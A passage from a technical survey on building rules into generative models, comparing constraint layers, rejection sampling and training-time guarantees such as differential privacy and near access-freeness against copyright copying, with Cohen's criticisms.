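The added term is always positive, so b > a for every output, and training can shape the difference like any other quantity. This method reduced the scores to between 0.04 and 0.10, but it worked badly for whole numbers and for differences that were already easy to learn. A mixed version therefore chooses one of the two methods for each column. Across the six datasets from the earlier work, it beat the constraint layer on three and tied on three.

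Other recent work builds rules in differently. *Constrained Tabular Diffusion for Finance* (2026) enforces them at every sampling step of a diffusion model, without retraining it. *JANUS* (2026) reports no violations in 523 experiments and a fidelity score of 0.939, compared with 0.990 for an ideal generator. That score measures single columns and the correlations between them, so it could miss the kind of distortion Upreti and Belle found.

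For rules that have a formula, building them in is usually better than verifying them. A verifier can at best confirm that an unconstrained generator satisfies the rule, whereas a constraint layer makes its outputs satisfy it. Verification wouldn't have caught the loss of realism, because zero-length taxi trips satisfy the specification. But a layer can't enforce "looks like a car", and it can hide how little the generator has learned. A generator that breaks a rule in 95% of its outputs without the layer may also be getting other features of the data wrong.

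### Discarding bad outputs

A simpler method is rejection, which generates outputs until one passes a check. The check can be any program, including a judge network. The accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities, so rejection does not concentrate them on a boundary.

Rejection sampling needs an average of one divided by the acceptance rate attempts to produce a valid output. If ten independent rules each hold half the time, one output in 1,024 passes them all. For one set of loan records, Stoian and Giunchiglia needed 0.07 seconds to generate 1,000 unchecked records, 0.14 seconds with their constraint layer and 1.54 seconds with rejection. For the house sales data, where every output broke a rule, rejection produced nothing in 24 hours.

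Rejection can also make the data less useful. In 17 of 20 comparisons, classifiers trained on the accepted records did worse on real data than classifiers trained on unfiltered records. A likely reason is that rejection removes most of the outputs in any region where the generator often breaks the rules, even if real data are common there.

Filtering outputs with a judge network guarantees only that the judge accepted them. Suppose 10% of a generator's images are bad, and the judge accepts 5% of the bad images and 95% of the good ones. About 0.6% of the accepted images are then bad.

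Rejection is often the best choice when a formula can check the finished output, as with the planned paths. But it doesn't limit how long a user will wait. A conditional generator might work for most requests and never produce an acceptable output for one of them. Verifying a chance constraint would limit the average number of attempts. If a verifier proved that at most half of the draws fail for every request in a range, each of those requests would take at most two attempts on average.

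### Guarantees from the way a model was trained

Developers can also limit what a generator copies from its training data. Differential privacy does this by adding randomness to training. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one example, and let T be the training algorithm. Training is ε-differentially private if

P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[T(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible trained models and every such pair of datasets. This ε is a privacy parameter, not the failure probability in a chance constraint. The same inequality holds for anything people later compute from the model, including its outputs. If a GAN trained without a certain photograph would reproduce it with probability one in a billion, a GAN trained with it and ε = 1 would do so with probability at most 2.7 in a billion. Repeated examples weaken the guarantee. With ten copies of the photograph in the dataset, the factor rises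 from 2.7 to about 22,000. Stoian and colleagues list DPGAN and PATE-GAN among the tabular GANs that use differential privacy.

#### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a condition aimed at copying only. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, they compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every request x, every such work C and every possible output y,

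p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

The model is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce anything similar to C. The safe model could do so only by coincidence, unless the request itself contains the work.

Their simplest algorithm splits the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every output, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model reproduces one memorised work half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. Each memorised work has probability zero under the model that never saw it, so the combined model never produces either work. It is twice as likely as either original model to produce any other output, so k = 1.

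A second algorithm draws an output from a model trained on all the data and rejects it if that model gives it a much higher probability than one of the two models trained on half the data does. Vyas and colleagues tested this on a diffusion model whose training set contained many copies of two particular images. Rejecting 3.5% of the outputs left no copies among 2,000 samples. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the copying rate is below 0.15%. Their theoretical bound on the probability of an exact copy of a given image is far stronger, below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, but it relies on an estimate of how probable typical images are.

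Both algorithms need the probability of each output, so they don't suit an ordinary GAN. Two GANs trained on different halves of the data would almost never generate exactly the same image. The smaller of the two probabilities would be zero nearly everywhere, so no finite k would be possible.

#### Criticisms

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that near access-free models can still allow verbatim copying. One weakness is that the condition limits each request separately. Cohen constructed models that satisfy the condition for arbitrarily small k but leak a little of the training data with each answer. After enough requests, a user could recover the whole dataset with probability above 99%.

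The other weakness is that the algorithm that combines two models can return a protected book in full, even when the request contains no protected text. Suppose one model always answers a description of a book's plot with the book's full text, while the other gives that text a tiny probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every output except the book, so after rescaling the combined model always returns the book. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k depends on the request and is enormous for this one.

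Cohen reports an argument by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that the condition rests on a misreading of the law, because copying a work is not excused by the fact that one would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Several critics also doubt that anyone can remove enough duplicates from a large dataset, which is also a problem for differential privacy.

Cohen proposes a different standard, which protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. Differentially private training meets this standard if each copyrighted work influences at most one training example. The probability of copying is then at most about e^ε·β·N, where β is the probability that the user would copy by accident without the model having seen the work, and N is the number of works the dataset gives access to. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, this bound is below 10% only if β is below about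 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen gives 10⁻⁶, which does not match the formula.) Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, and describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

#### What training guarantees leave open

Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm, and near access-freeness compares the output probabilities of several models, so neither requires anyone to analyse the trained weights. Both limit the generated distribution for models of any size. A verifier can't easily establish such a limit, because no formula defines "substantially similar to a copyrighted work".

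However, a generator of pure noise would satisfy both conditions, so they can't replace a proof about quality or correctness. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's account of the training, because private and ordinary training could produce the same weights, and inspecting the finished model can't confirm a differential privacy guarantee. A verifier could at least check a small GAN directly. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this when they searched, for each training image, for the closest image their runway generator could produce. A proved minimum distance would rule out near-exact copies of a particular photograph, however the developer had trained the network.
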